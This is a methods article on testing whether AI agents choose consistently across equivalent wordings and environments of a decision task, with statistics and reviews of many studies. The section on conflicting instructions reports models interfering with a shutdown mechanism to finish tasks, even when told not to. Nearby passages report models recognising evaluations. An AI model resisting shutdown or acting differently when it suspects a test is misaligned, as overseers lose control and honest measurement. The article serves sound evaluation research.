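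A new cover story brings in what the model has learned about the new subject. The model may assume that insurance covers flooded stock, or that pumps rarely fail, even if the report contradicts this. The story can also change what the outcomes are worth. If every crate is worth ten times as much as a file, the choice should stay the same, because both options become ten times as valuable. But if the warehouse has to fill an urgent order for 200 crates, the first 200 matter much more than the rest, and the certain plan becomes more attractive. One story may also look more like a test than the other.

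Changing the number of steps carries the most risk because it alters the process itself. Ravindran and Barto's original map assumes that every action takes one step. Their *SMDP Homomorphisms* extends it to semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions can take different amounts of time. An agent can also go wrong at each extra step. If it has a 2% chance of getting stuck at each step, it will complete a three-step task 94% of the time and a ten-step task only 82% of the time.

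Extra steps distort the test most when they affect only one option. If Plan A requires six separate requests to move the crates while Plan B, the gamble, requires one, an agent that prefers short solutions will favor Plan B. Adding the steps before the choice avoids this problem because every run has to go through them. Introducing kinds of change one at a time, starting with formats, also helps the experimenter tell which of them affected the agent.

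### Comparing end states

Neither procedure is the correct answer, so the experimenter can't score the agent's choices as right or wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" shouldn't change the label. If the label changes, the program has a fault, even if nobody has decided which label is correct.

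The rule that connects the outputs is a metamorphic relation. For the file-recovery agent, the relation is that it should make the same choice with the disk as with the warehouse. As in a comparison of frames, the relation has to apply to choice rates, not single pairs of runs. In *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a test of an agent can pass, fail or remain inconclusive, but it is inconclusive only when there are too few runs to decide.

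An agent's output can be a long series of messages and tool calls, most of which don't matter, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares end states, meaning the condition of the environment when the agent has finished. Gupta defines an *action metamorphic relation* as a change to the task description and a rule for how the end states with and without the change should be related. Usually the rule is that both must satisfy the same goal. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. A program then checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on the $300 flight, and a booking on only the $500 flight fails. The order of the agent's searches and the wording of its messages don't affect the check.

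Ignoring the agent's route to a decision makes sense because the route varies even when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to take similar kinds of actions from one run to the next but in a different order.

An end-state check misses differences in any part of the state it doesn't cover. Gupta's flight check covers only the cheaper flight, so it would also pass an agent that booked both. Two different end states can also satisfy the same goal. The file-recovery experiment has no goal that separates right from wrong choices, so it has to compare the end states directly, including which procedure ran and how many items are left.

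Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original descriptions and 88.1% with the most heavily altered ones. Each level had 160 runs, so the difference is 14 runs. Half of the runs also included artificial tool failures.

Some of the alterations may have changed the task. The heaviest level added irrelevant information and corrections partway through, which give the agent more to sort out. But Gupta found the steepest drop at the lighter level, where only synonyms, date formats and the order of requirements changed. Gupta also lists replacing "2024-01-15" with "tomorrow", which preserves the task only if the agent can find out that today is January 14.

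### Pairing the environment seeds

End states also depend on luck. If the agent gambles in both environments, it may save all 600 files and lose all 600 crates, even though it made the same choice twice. The experimenter can prevent this by pairing the environment seeds, which means giving matching runs the same random events. For each pair of runs, the software draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, and the gamble succeeds in both environments if *u* is below 1/3. The end states then match if and only if the choices match.

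Pairing affects the choice rates only if something random happens before the agent chooses. Suppose half of all disk reports and half of all flood reports contain an alarming line, and agents take the certain option 90% of the time after reading it and 50% of the time otherwise. In ten runs per environment, the line might appear seven times for the disk and three times for the warehouse. The expected choice rates would then be 78% and 62%, a 16-point gap not caused by the change of environment. With paired seeds, the line appears equally often in both.

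Drawing all random events in advance and storing them in a list that both programs read is safer than starting both programs with the same seed. With a shared seed, if the warehouse program draws one extra random number, perhaps to invent a supplier's name, every later draw shifts by one place and the pairs no longer match. The experiment also needs many different pairs, because a single pair would test only one disk and one warehouse.

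These seeds control only the environment. Giving the model the same sampling seed in both environments doesn't produce matching runs, because the two environments contain different text, which changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

### How agents respond to changed environments

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing sets of tasks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes a database of bookings. The researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier check had found to be free of errors.

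Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task in its original form, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. To test robustness to wording, they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. To test robustness to the environment, they changed names, data formats and the structure of replies. They then compared the success rate under each kind of change with the success rate on the original tasks.

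Most models performed almost as well in the changed environments as in the original ones. The effect of paraphrasing varied much more between models, and the latest ones generally did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues find this contrast counterintuitive, since the same agents also coped well with tool failures.

The contrast may be due more to the changes tested than to the agents. The environment changes were mostly to format, the safest kind, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that these changes cover only some of the shifts agents meet in practice. They didn't test a new cover story or a longer series of steps. On GAIA, the environment changes also altered the question, for example by adding "Please" and "Thank you", so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of environment and wording.

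The paraphrases didn't always keep the task the same. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent can skip two steps of the reasoning. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also adopted the new style in messages after the initial request.

The results measure success, which is only indirect evidence about choices. A run on τ-bench succeeds only if the final database matches a fixed target, so two successful runs have reached the same end state. But each of those tasks has a correct answer that guides the agent's choices. The file-recovery scenario has no such answer, so a change of format that never makes an agent fail a booking task could still change which of two equally good procedures it chooses.

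## Checking that the variants pose the same decision

The experimenter has to check every wording and every environment before the main runs. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that people have fewer bad texts to read.

### Numbers, options and constraints

For each text, a checker fills in a form with the options, each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the constraints, such as the missing backup. Two texts pass if their forms match. For the loss frame, the checker converts losses into files left, so "loses 400 files for certain" becomes 200 files left with probability 1.

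A program that only compares the numbers in two texts can miss serious errors. "A 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving none" contains the same numbers as "a 2/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 1/3 chance of saving none", but the second gamble saves 400 files on average instead of 200. The form catches this error because it links each number to its outcome.

The form should also include a question about what the text adds. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would first attend to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged, such as a camera in water. When they had another model reword their questions, they told it to keep the numbers, the setting, and both actions in their original order, and not to add hazards, conclusions about risk, moral rules or a third option. In the file-recovery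 texts, "only a 1/3 chance of saving all 600" has the right number, but "only" suggests that the gamble is a bad idea.

For an environment, the experimenter can run a script that launches each procedure many times without the agent. About 333 of 1,000 gambles should succeed, give or take 30. The script should also try to launch the second procedure after the first, to confirm that the software blocks it.

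### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts are logically equivalent if each entails the other. Checking only one direction can miss omissions. A text that mentions the missing backup entails a shorter text that leaves it out, but the shorter text doesn't entail the longer one.

Some small language models specialize in estimating the probability that one text entails another. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, combine the two directions into one score:

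P(a ≡ b) = √( P(a ⇒ b) × P(b ⇒ a) )

If the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.60, the combined score is about 0.77. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.75 in a two-way check of reworded questions. The combined score would pass despite serious doubt about one direction, so it is safer to require each probability to exceed the threshold.

A cheaper method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are. But as Wullschleger and colleagues point out, two texts can be similar without meaning the same thing. "Saves 200 files" and "loses 200 files" share a topic and most of their words, so they may well get a high similarity score.

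High similarity also doesn't guarantee that a model will treat two texts alike. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of the instructions for models that grade answers. The versions had an average similarity of 0.93, but agreement between the resulting grades ranged from no better than chance to fairly high. Similarity didn't predict agreement, although nearly all the similarity scores lay between 0.92 and 0.95, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

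Entailment models may not detect that saving 200 of 600 files means losing 400, because that takes arithmetic. They are more useful for comparing wordings within a frame, and the form is used to compare one frame with another. They also miss anything a reader would guess from a text but that doesn't strictly follow from it.

### Model judges that must agree

A larger language model can judge whether the two texts are interchangeable. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this, but the same model had written the paraphrases. A model that misses a change while writing may miss it again while judging.

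Researchers compared the results of their automatic checks with human judgments on about 1,250 pairs of questions. Agreement ranged from 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 98.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mathematics problems may be harder to reword safely because they contain more details that affect the answer.

Requiring a second model to agree raised the figure for GSM8K to about 97.7%. Faghih and colleagues then rechecked how often the original wording led to a right answer and the majority of all wordings to a wrong one, or the reverse.

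| Model tested on GSM8K | Mismatches with one judge | Mismatches with two judges (GPT-5 added) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

They conclude that loose filtering doesn't explain the instability. That is convincing for the two weaker models, whose results hardly changed. But for GPT-4.1-mini, the second judge removed about half of the mismatches. Part of that drop may have come from having fewer paraphrases per question (7.3 on average, down from 8.4) rather than from removing invalid ones. Still, when a model has fewer real inconsistencies, bad variants could account for a larger share of its apparent ones.

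Judges differ greatly in strictness. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, only 4.4 paraphrases per question remained. A very strict judge may mostly keep paraphrases that resemble the original, which would make the set less varied.

Li and colleagues used two judges that hadn't written the texts. Each judge decided separately whether a reworded question had the same meaning, kept the constraints, was natural English, and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped a question if either judge rejected it on any point, which reduced the set from 285 to 262. They also read 50 of the accepted questions themselves and found no changes of meaning. This suggests such changes were rare, but if 6% of the accepted questions had changed the meaning, a random sample of 50 would still have contained none of them about 5% of the time.

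One of the two judges, GLM 5.3 Flash, was also one of the four models they then tested on these questions. A model is likely to accept texts it reads the same way as the original and reject those it reads differently. It is better to use judges that aren't being tested.

### Human annotators

Models may miss the same problems, so people should check at least a sample of the texts. They should finish before the agent's first run and shouldn't know which verdict would help the experimenter.

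Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) followed both rules in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They reworded instructions for agents in a simulated household, such as "put a book in sidetable". Three annotators then judged 328 of the 6,554 reworded instructions, chosen to cover all 29 types of rewording. A majority accepted 98.8% of them, but all three agreed on only 88.1%. The authors reviewed the 39 split decisions and rejected nine, which left 97.3% accepted.

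Reporting only the majority vote would have hidden most of the doubtful cases. The final figure isn't fully independent, since the annotators belonged to the research group and the authors settled the split votes. Because of sampling error, nine rejections out of 328 are compatible with an error rate between about 1.5% and 5%.

The average error rate also understates the rate for some types of variant. All nine errors came from replacing words, such as "cloth" with "wipe" or "pot" with "saucepan". Ten of the 29 types, covering about 113 of the 328 pairs, replace an object's name with a synonym. If all the errors were in these types, as the published examples suggest, their error rate was about 8%. The agents' success also fell most on these types. An 8% error rate is much too low to explain those falls, but it would have made a smaller effect hard to interpret.

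The wording of the question also matters, because annotators may say yes too quickly if asked "Do these texts mean the same?" When Li and colleagues screened their original scenes, they asked five reviewers whether any omitted condition would materially change the comparison, and required four to agree that none would. For the file-recovery texts, a useful question is "Does either text tell you anything relevant to the choice that the other doesn't?"

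Annotators can also carry out the task under different versions of the instructions, which shows whether the wording changes their results. Subasic and colleagues did this with instructions for grading answers. They first asked people to rate whether pairs of versions required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Ten annotators then graded 650 items under the different versions.

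The researchers measured how often the grades agreed using kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed share of agreement and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The human graders reached 0.80. The models' average was much lower, but Subasic and colleagues report it as 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another. Repeated runs of the models with unchanged instructions reached 0.89, so chance variation between runs explains little of the drop.

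The comparison may even favor the models, because the human figures include disagreements between people. But the researchers rescaled those figures to run from 0 to 1, which may have raised them.

This method works for neutral rewrites within one frame. It can't establish whether a gain text and a loss text pose the same decision, since people often choose differently under the two frames even when they understand both.

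### Asking the agent to restate the decision

The previous checks don't show whether the agent understands the texts. The experimenter can test this in extra runs by having the agent read the disk report and then asking it how many files each procedure would leave, with what probabilities, and whether it could run both procedures. A program compares the answers with the form. This check comes last because the agent shouldn't see any of the texts before the experimenter has frozen the set.

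The questions belong in separate runs because answering them can change the choice. Li and colleagues took conversations in which a model, dots3-note-prev, had correctly stated that the object faced the greater risk, and edited its answers to favor neither side. When the conversations continued, the model chose the object 82% of the time, compared with 97% with its original answers left in. In the file-recovery test, asking about the payoffs just before the choice could hide a framing effect that would otherwise appear.

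Restatements can show that an agent has misread the situation. In eight of the scenes, Li and colleagues asked a decision model called Jev about both risks before asking it to choose. In 39 of 64 conversations, it rated the object's risk as low, and it then attended to the person or animal first every time. In the other 25 conversations, it chose the object 23 times. Most of its choices matched its stated view of the risks, even when that view was wrong.

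An agent that restates the facts correctly won't necessarily use them in its decision. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5-27B identified the greater risk correctly in every conversation about the same eight scenes, but attended to the person or animal first in 58% of those conversations. Li and colleagues don't call this irrational, because a model may give weight to other considerations, such as a duty of care.

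The household agents show a similar gap. The larger agents that Kim and colleagues tested matched a synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time when given a complete list of objects. But when agents came across the object during a task, they took it over 90% of the time if the instruction used its original name and only 20–56% of the time if the instruction used a synonym.

Suppose the file-recovery agent misstates the payoffs in 2% of runs under the gain frame and 20% under the loss frame. A difference in its choices could come from misreading. But if people understand both texts, the loss text is still valid, and the experimenter should keep it and report the misreading rates alongside the choices.

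### How invalid variants affect the results

No combination of checks removes every bad variant, so it helps to work out how much damage the remaining ones can do. Let the flip rate be the share of compared pairs of runs in which the agent chooses differently. If each pair compares the original text with a variant, and a share *v* of the variants is invalid, then

F = (1 − v) × F_valid + v × F_invalid

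where *F* is the observed flip rate and the other two are the flip rates on valid and invalid variants. F_invalid can't exceed 1, so invalid variants contribute at most *v* to the total. With the 2.7% error rate that Kim and colleagues found, up to 2.7 percentage points of flips may come from texts that changed the task.

If the observed flip rate is 10%, the rate on valid variants lies between 7.5% and 10.3%. If the observed rate is 3%, the rate on valid variants could be as low as 0.3%, so nearly all the observed flips could come from invalid variants. When both texts in a pair are variants, an error in either one can cause a flip, so the most that invalid variants could add to the flip rate rises from 2.7 points to 1 − 0.973², or 5.3 points.

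A small set of variants needs closer reading than these averages suggest. Each frame of the file-recovery grid has five wordings, so one invalid wording can shift the frame's average choice rate by up to 20 percentage points. The grid has only ten basic texts, so several people can check every one.

Experimenters should never drop a variant because the agent's choice changed on it. Suppose the agent changes its choice on 15 of 100 variants, and the experimenter rereads only those 15, finds fault with ten and removes them. That leaves five changes among 90 variants, so the rate falls from 15% to under 6%. Reading the other 85 just as critically might have removed the same proportion of them and left the rate unchanged.

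Li and colleagues avoided this by ignoring the tested models' answers when they selected texts. Kim and colleagues kept all nine doubtful instructions because they wanted to know whether agents understood rare synonyms, and some of the instructions used real but archaic words, such as "cackleberry" for an egg. In an invariance test, it is better to replace doubtful texts before the first run. If someone finds an error later, a person who doesn't know the agent's choices should review all the variants by the same rule. The experimenter can then report the results with and without the rejected texts.

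### Logically equal texts can carry different information

Two texts can pass every check and still suggest different things to a reader. In one experiment in Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one. Some then had to hand over the "half-full" glass and others the "half-empty" one. Those asked for the half-empty glass were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

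"Half full" and "half empty" describe the same amount of water, but the speaker's choice of phrase gives a clue about the glass's past. A listener who uses the clue is reasoning well. Sher and McKenzie therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two phrasings are information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

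In the file-recovery test, the agent may infer from "loses 400 files" that the owner expected to keep everything, or that whoever wrote the report is warning against the procedure. Language models learn largely from human-written text, so they may have picked up such associations. The experimenter could add a sentence to both frames explaining that software chose the wording at random. This gives the agent a reason to ignore what the wording implies, but the sentence would look odd in a disk report.

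David Mandel's *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) raised a more specific problem, which is that people often read a number as a minimum. For example, someone with $25 can truthfully say they have the $20 for a ticket. In two of Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact, but appeared when the text said "at least". In a third, most participants read the numbers in the standard texts as minimums without prompting.

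This reading can produce the classic reversal without any inconsistency. Suppose a reader takes "at least" to mean 30 more on average. In the gain frame, the certain procedure then saves about 230 files, which beats the gamble's average of 200. In the loss frame, it loses about 430 and leaves 170, so the gamble is better. The gamble doesn't change, because "all 600" and "none" leave no room for more. Adding "for certain" doesn't rule out this reading, since a procedure can be certain to save at least 200 files.

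Other researchers dispute how much of the effect this explains. In a 2013 post on the blog *Data Colada*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported that they repeated the disease problem with the word "exactly" and still found a framing effect. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin explained the missing information to participants and quizzed them on it. Their paper, *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), reports strong framing effects even among people who understood that saving 200 meant losing 400. DeKay's more recent results with complete descriptions are consistent with these findings. The "at least" reading can therefore contribute to the effect in people, but isn't necessary for it.

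An experimenter can test an agent without settling this dispute. Adding "exactly" rules out the "at least" reading, and stating both outcomes means the agent doesn't have to infer one of them.

| Option | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Certain procedure | Procedure A saves exactly 200 files and loses exactly 400. | Procedure A loses exactly 400 files and saves exactly 200. |
| Gamble | Procedure B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 files and losing none, and a 2/3 chance of saving none and losing all 600. | Procedure B has a 1/3 chance of losing no files and saving all 600, and a 2/3 chance of losing all 600 and saving none. |

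These texts are more clearly equivalent, but the frames now differ only in which outcome comes first. An agent that chooses consistently here might still change its choice with the frame when given the shorter texts. The experimenter can run both sets and report them separately. If an effect appears only with the shorter texts, the cause could be their ambiguity or the stronger contrast between their frames. A third set that uses "exactly" but gives only one outcome in each text would help separate these explanations.

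### Conflicting instructions

An agent with two conflicting instructions has to guess which one matters more, and the wording may influence its guess. This problem is at the center of a dispute about experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behavior in AI systems. Palisade reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed this to unclear priorities. The models had to finish the task but also allow the shutdown, which would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took precedence, all three models they tested complied in every run.

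In a partial answer from Palisade, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) agree that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction affected the results. But some models still interfered in up to 97% of runs when explicitly told not to, and unclear wording alone seems unlikely to explain such a high rate. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because forbidding interference is different from ranking the shutdown above the task.

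Two variants pose different decisions if one ranks the agent's instructions and the other leaves their priority open. For example, an owner might tell the file-recovery agent to save as many files as possible and to avoid losing everything. If one variant makes the second request sound more important, the agent has a reason to choose the procedure whose result is certain. The safest solution is to state the goals and their priority in the fixed opening, which is the same in every variant.

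### Variants that look more like a test

An agent may behave differently if no real files seem to be at stake, which can skew the comparison when one variant looks more artificial than another. For example, the disk version might have realistic logs and timestamps while the warehouse version has a folder called `scenario_2`. The numbers 600, 400 and 200 could also make a variant recognizable as the disease problem.

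Models can often recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. In about 83% of pairs containing one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Newer models may do better.

Such suspicions also appear in models' reasoning during a task. Google DeepMind used a model to classify Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in runs where Gemini didn't immediately comply with the shutdown. In 33% of these runs, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the instructions included a warning about the shutdown, the figure was 89%, although there were fewer such runs. A small addition to the text may therefore have made the situation seem more like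 a puzzle. But without the same figures for runs in which Gemini complied, we can't tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

The experimenter can ask several models and a few people to rate how likely each variant is to be a test. The agent under test should give its ratings in runs separate from the main ones, since the question could make it suspicious. If the disk version gets an average rating of 30% and the warehouse version 70%, the experimenter should make the warehouse version more realistic before the main runs. The experimenter can also count how often the agent mentions a test in its reasoning under each variant, though an agent may suspect one without mentioning it.

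## Recording the choice and measuring how far it moves

Once the variants pose the same decision, the experimenter needs a rule for identifying the agent's choice in each run. For the file-recovery agent, the choice can be the first procedure it launches, as shown in the command log. Many studies instead use a program to search the model's written reply for an answer, and these programs make mistakes.

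Mistakes that are equally common under both frames make a real framing effect look smaller. Suppose the agent takes the certain procedure at rate *p* and the program records the wrong option in a share *e* of runs. The recorded rate is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

so the recorded difference between two frames is 1 − 2e times the true one. With 5% errors, a 10-point difference shrinks to 9 points.

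Recording mistakes that are more common under one frame can make a framing effect appear where none exists. If the agent takes the certain procedure in 70% of runs under both frames, but the program misreads 10% of runs under the loss frame only, the recorded rates are 70% and 66%.

### Unreadable replies

A new wording can change the format of a reply without changing the answer. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and reply in JSON, using a base prompt and three paraphrases with the same requirements. Under one paraphrase, the share of LLaMA-3-8B's replies that contained readable JSON fell from 94.7% to 14.8%. But when they looked for a category name in any format, the model's answers to the base prompt and the paraphrases often agreed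 on more than 90% of the articles.

With a strict scoring program, a change of format like this would look like a large framing effect. Suppose the file-recovery agent takes the certain procedure in 70% of runs under both frames, but its replies are readable 94.7% of the time under the gain frame and 14.8% under the loss frame. A program that counts every unreadable reply as "not the certain procedure" would report choice rates of 66% and 10%.

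Discarding the unreadable replies solves the problem only if they contain the same mix of choices as the readable ones. If the agent gives long explanations when it gambles, the program might be unable to read half of its gambles under the loss frame. Out of 100 runs, the program would then read 70 certain choices and 15 gambles, and report that the agent chose the certain option 82% of the time, when the true rate was 70%.

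Even at temperature 0, a model may respond to a reworded prompt with something other than an allowed answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five compact models at that setting with prompts that asked for a bare label or a single choice. When they reworded the prompts, about 78% of the replies were not among the allowed answers. Some of the reworded prompts were longer than the originals, which may have led to longer replies.

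A command log avoids most of these problems, but an agent can still request a tool in a format that the software can't read. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want." and recorded whether they produced anything. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing in either a nearly empty sandbox or folders full of public-service records. In the sandbox, the software couldn't read 54.7% of its turns, so its lack of output there is weak evidence of what it would have done. In the folders, almost all its actions were valid, so unreadable requests don't explain why it produced nothing. The log has to include failed requests so that researchers can tell such cases apart.

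### Changing the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers have found in language models comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scorer picks the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, without using a written reply. Hua and colleagues compared this method with letting the model write a reply and asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether the reply matched the correct answer.

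They ranked four open models by accuracy under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the conventional scorer to 0.92 with the judge. With the conventional scorer, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point with the judge.

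The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scoring program could already recognize equivalent expressions, and it did about as well as the judge (0.959 versus 0.965). A carefully written rule can therefore be enough.

The multiple-choice comparison changes both how the models answer and how their answers are scored, so some of the improvement may come from letting them write a reply. A model's accuracy can also stay stable while its individual answers change. People checked a sample of the answers and found that for 27% of the questions, a model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 48%.

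A judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions, as Subasic and colleagues found when models graded answers. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They compared a judge's agreement across the two versions with its agreement across repeated runs of the same version. Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on three tasks with two possible answers. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, they could show a loss of more than 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, on two of the four tasks. They didn't have anyone independently check that the paired instructions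 asked for the same judgment.

These findings are compatible because a judge can be far steadier than a comparison of answer probabilities and still change some verdicts when its instructions change. An experimenter can keep the judge's instructions the same for every run of a framing test, but the judge might still read replies about saving files differently from replies about losing them. If the experimenter can't use a command log, people who don't know which frame was used should check a sample of the judge's verdicts from each frame.

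### Refusals and missing answers

Sometimes the file-recovery agent will launch neither procedure. It may refuse, ask the owner what to do, run out of steps or crash. The experimenter should record refusals separately from crashes and unreadable replies, because a refusal is a decision, while a crash or an unreadable reply leaves the agent's decision unknown.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reported refusals and malformed answers separately for their judges. When a Claude Sonnet model was asked to pick the more relevant of two passages, it declined 24.7% of the time and gave a malformed answer 22.4% of the time. Better software might fix the malformed answers, but not the refusals.

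Kozachek and Srivastava gave their agents no tool for contacting a user. In 32.4% of the runs with public-service records and an open-ended prompt, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. If it then wrote nothing, they counted the run as inaction. A tool for asking the owner would let the test record these requests separately from inaction, as long as the agent has it in every variant.

A change in refusals can itself be a framing effect. Suppose the agent behaves as follows in 100 runs under each frame.

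| Outcome | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Certain procedure | 70 | 50 |
| Gamble | 25 | 20 |
| Declined to choose | 5 | 30 |

If the experimenter leaves out refusals, the agent chooses the certain procedure 74% of the time under the gain frame and 71% under the loss frame, so the framing seems to have almost no effect. But the loss frame made the agent six times as likely to decline, which would matter to an owner who needs the files. Reporting the rates of all three outcomes makes this effect visible.

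The experimenter doesn't need to guess a missing answer to calculate how much it could change the result. In a voting experiment, Wang and Zhang compared two versions of a choice between A and B. They first looked for an exact answer in each reply, then for a looser pattern, and finally asked a model to classify ambiguous replies. That still left 98 of the 1,640 replies to the first version and 166 of the 1,640 to the second unclassified.

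| Assumption about the unclassified replies | B in the first version | B in the second version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None chose B | 70 (4.3%) | 1,128 (68.8%) | 64.5 points |
| Only those in the first version chose B | 168 (10.2%) | 1,128 (68.8%) | 58.5 points |
| Only those in the second version chose B | 70 (4.3%) | 1,294 (78.9%) | 74.6 points |

The gap therefore lies between 58.5 and 74.6 points, whatever the missing answers were. These bounds don't account for sampling error. They also count every unclassified reply as a vote, although some may have been refusals.

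The range is about 16 points wide because 6% of the answers are missing in the first version and 10% in the second. It can be much wider for a single family of models. Among the Claude models, 70 of 280 replies to the first version and 80 of 280 to the second were unclassified, so the reported gap of 71 points could be anywhere from 46 to 100.

Missing answers weaken a claim of invariance more than a claim of a large effect. If the agent's recorded choice rates are identical under both frames but 6% of answers are missing from each, the true rates could differ by up to 6 percentage points in either direction.

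### Measures of change

An experimenter can summarize the recorded choices in several ways. In the table, *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates at which the agent chose the certain procedure under the gain and loss frames, respectively.

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in choice rate | p₁ − p₂ | How much more often does the agent take this option under one frame? |
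| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)] | How strongly does the frame push the agent toward this option, given where it started? |
| Flip rate | Share of compared pairs of runs with different choices | How often would someone who used the other frame get a different decision? |
| Worst-case gap | Highest minus lowest choice rate among the wordings | How much could one unlucky choice of wording matter? |
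| Distance between action sequences | Number of edits that turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one | Did the agent take a different route? |

The difference in choice rate is the easiest measure to interpret. If the agent chooses the certain procedure 80% of the time under the gain frame and 70% under the loss frame, the difference is 10 percentage points, or 10 more choices of that procedure in every 100 runs.

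The same rates correspond to odds of 4 (0.80/0.20) and 2.33 (0.70/0.30), so the odds ratio is 1.71. The odds ratio is useful when the agent already strongly prefers one option. If a model answers A or B with a single token, the temperature formula gives odds of exp((z_A − z_B)/T) for A. A frame that raises z_A − z_B by δ multiplies the odds by exp(δ/T), whatever they were before. At temperature 1, a δ of 0.5 raises a choice rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 95% only to 97%. The odds ratio is 1.65 in both cases. At temperature 0.1, the same δ gives an odds ratio of 148, so odds ratios from different temperatures aren't comparable. An agent that reasons and uses tools before it chooses may not follow this formula.

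Readers often mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of rates. In Wang and Zhang's data, B was about 16 times as common in the second version, but the odds ratio was about 49. The odds ratio also becomes infinite if the agent takes an option in 20 of 20 runs under one frame and 18 of 20 under the other. Adding half a run to each count, a common correction, gives 5.5, but that result depends heavily on the correction.

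### Why flips barely show a small shift

The flip rate seems a natural measure of inconsistency, but it responds weakly to small framing effects. Take one run from each frame, with the runs independent of each other. The choices differ if the agent takes the certain procedure in the first run and gambles in the second, or the reverse:

F_between = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Two runs on an unchanged variant also differ sometimes, with probability 2p(1 − p). This is the retest baseline, and its average over the two frames is

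F_retest = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

F_between − F_retest = p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)²

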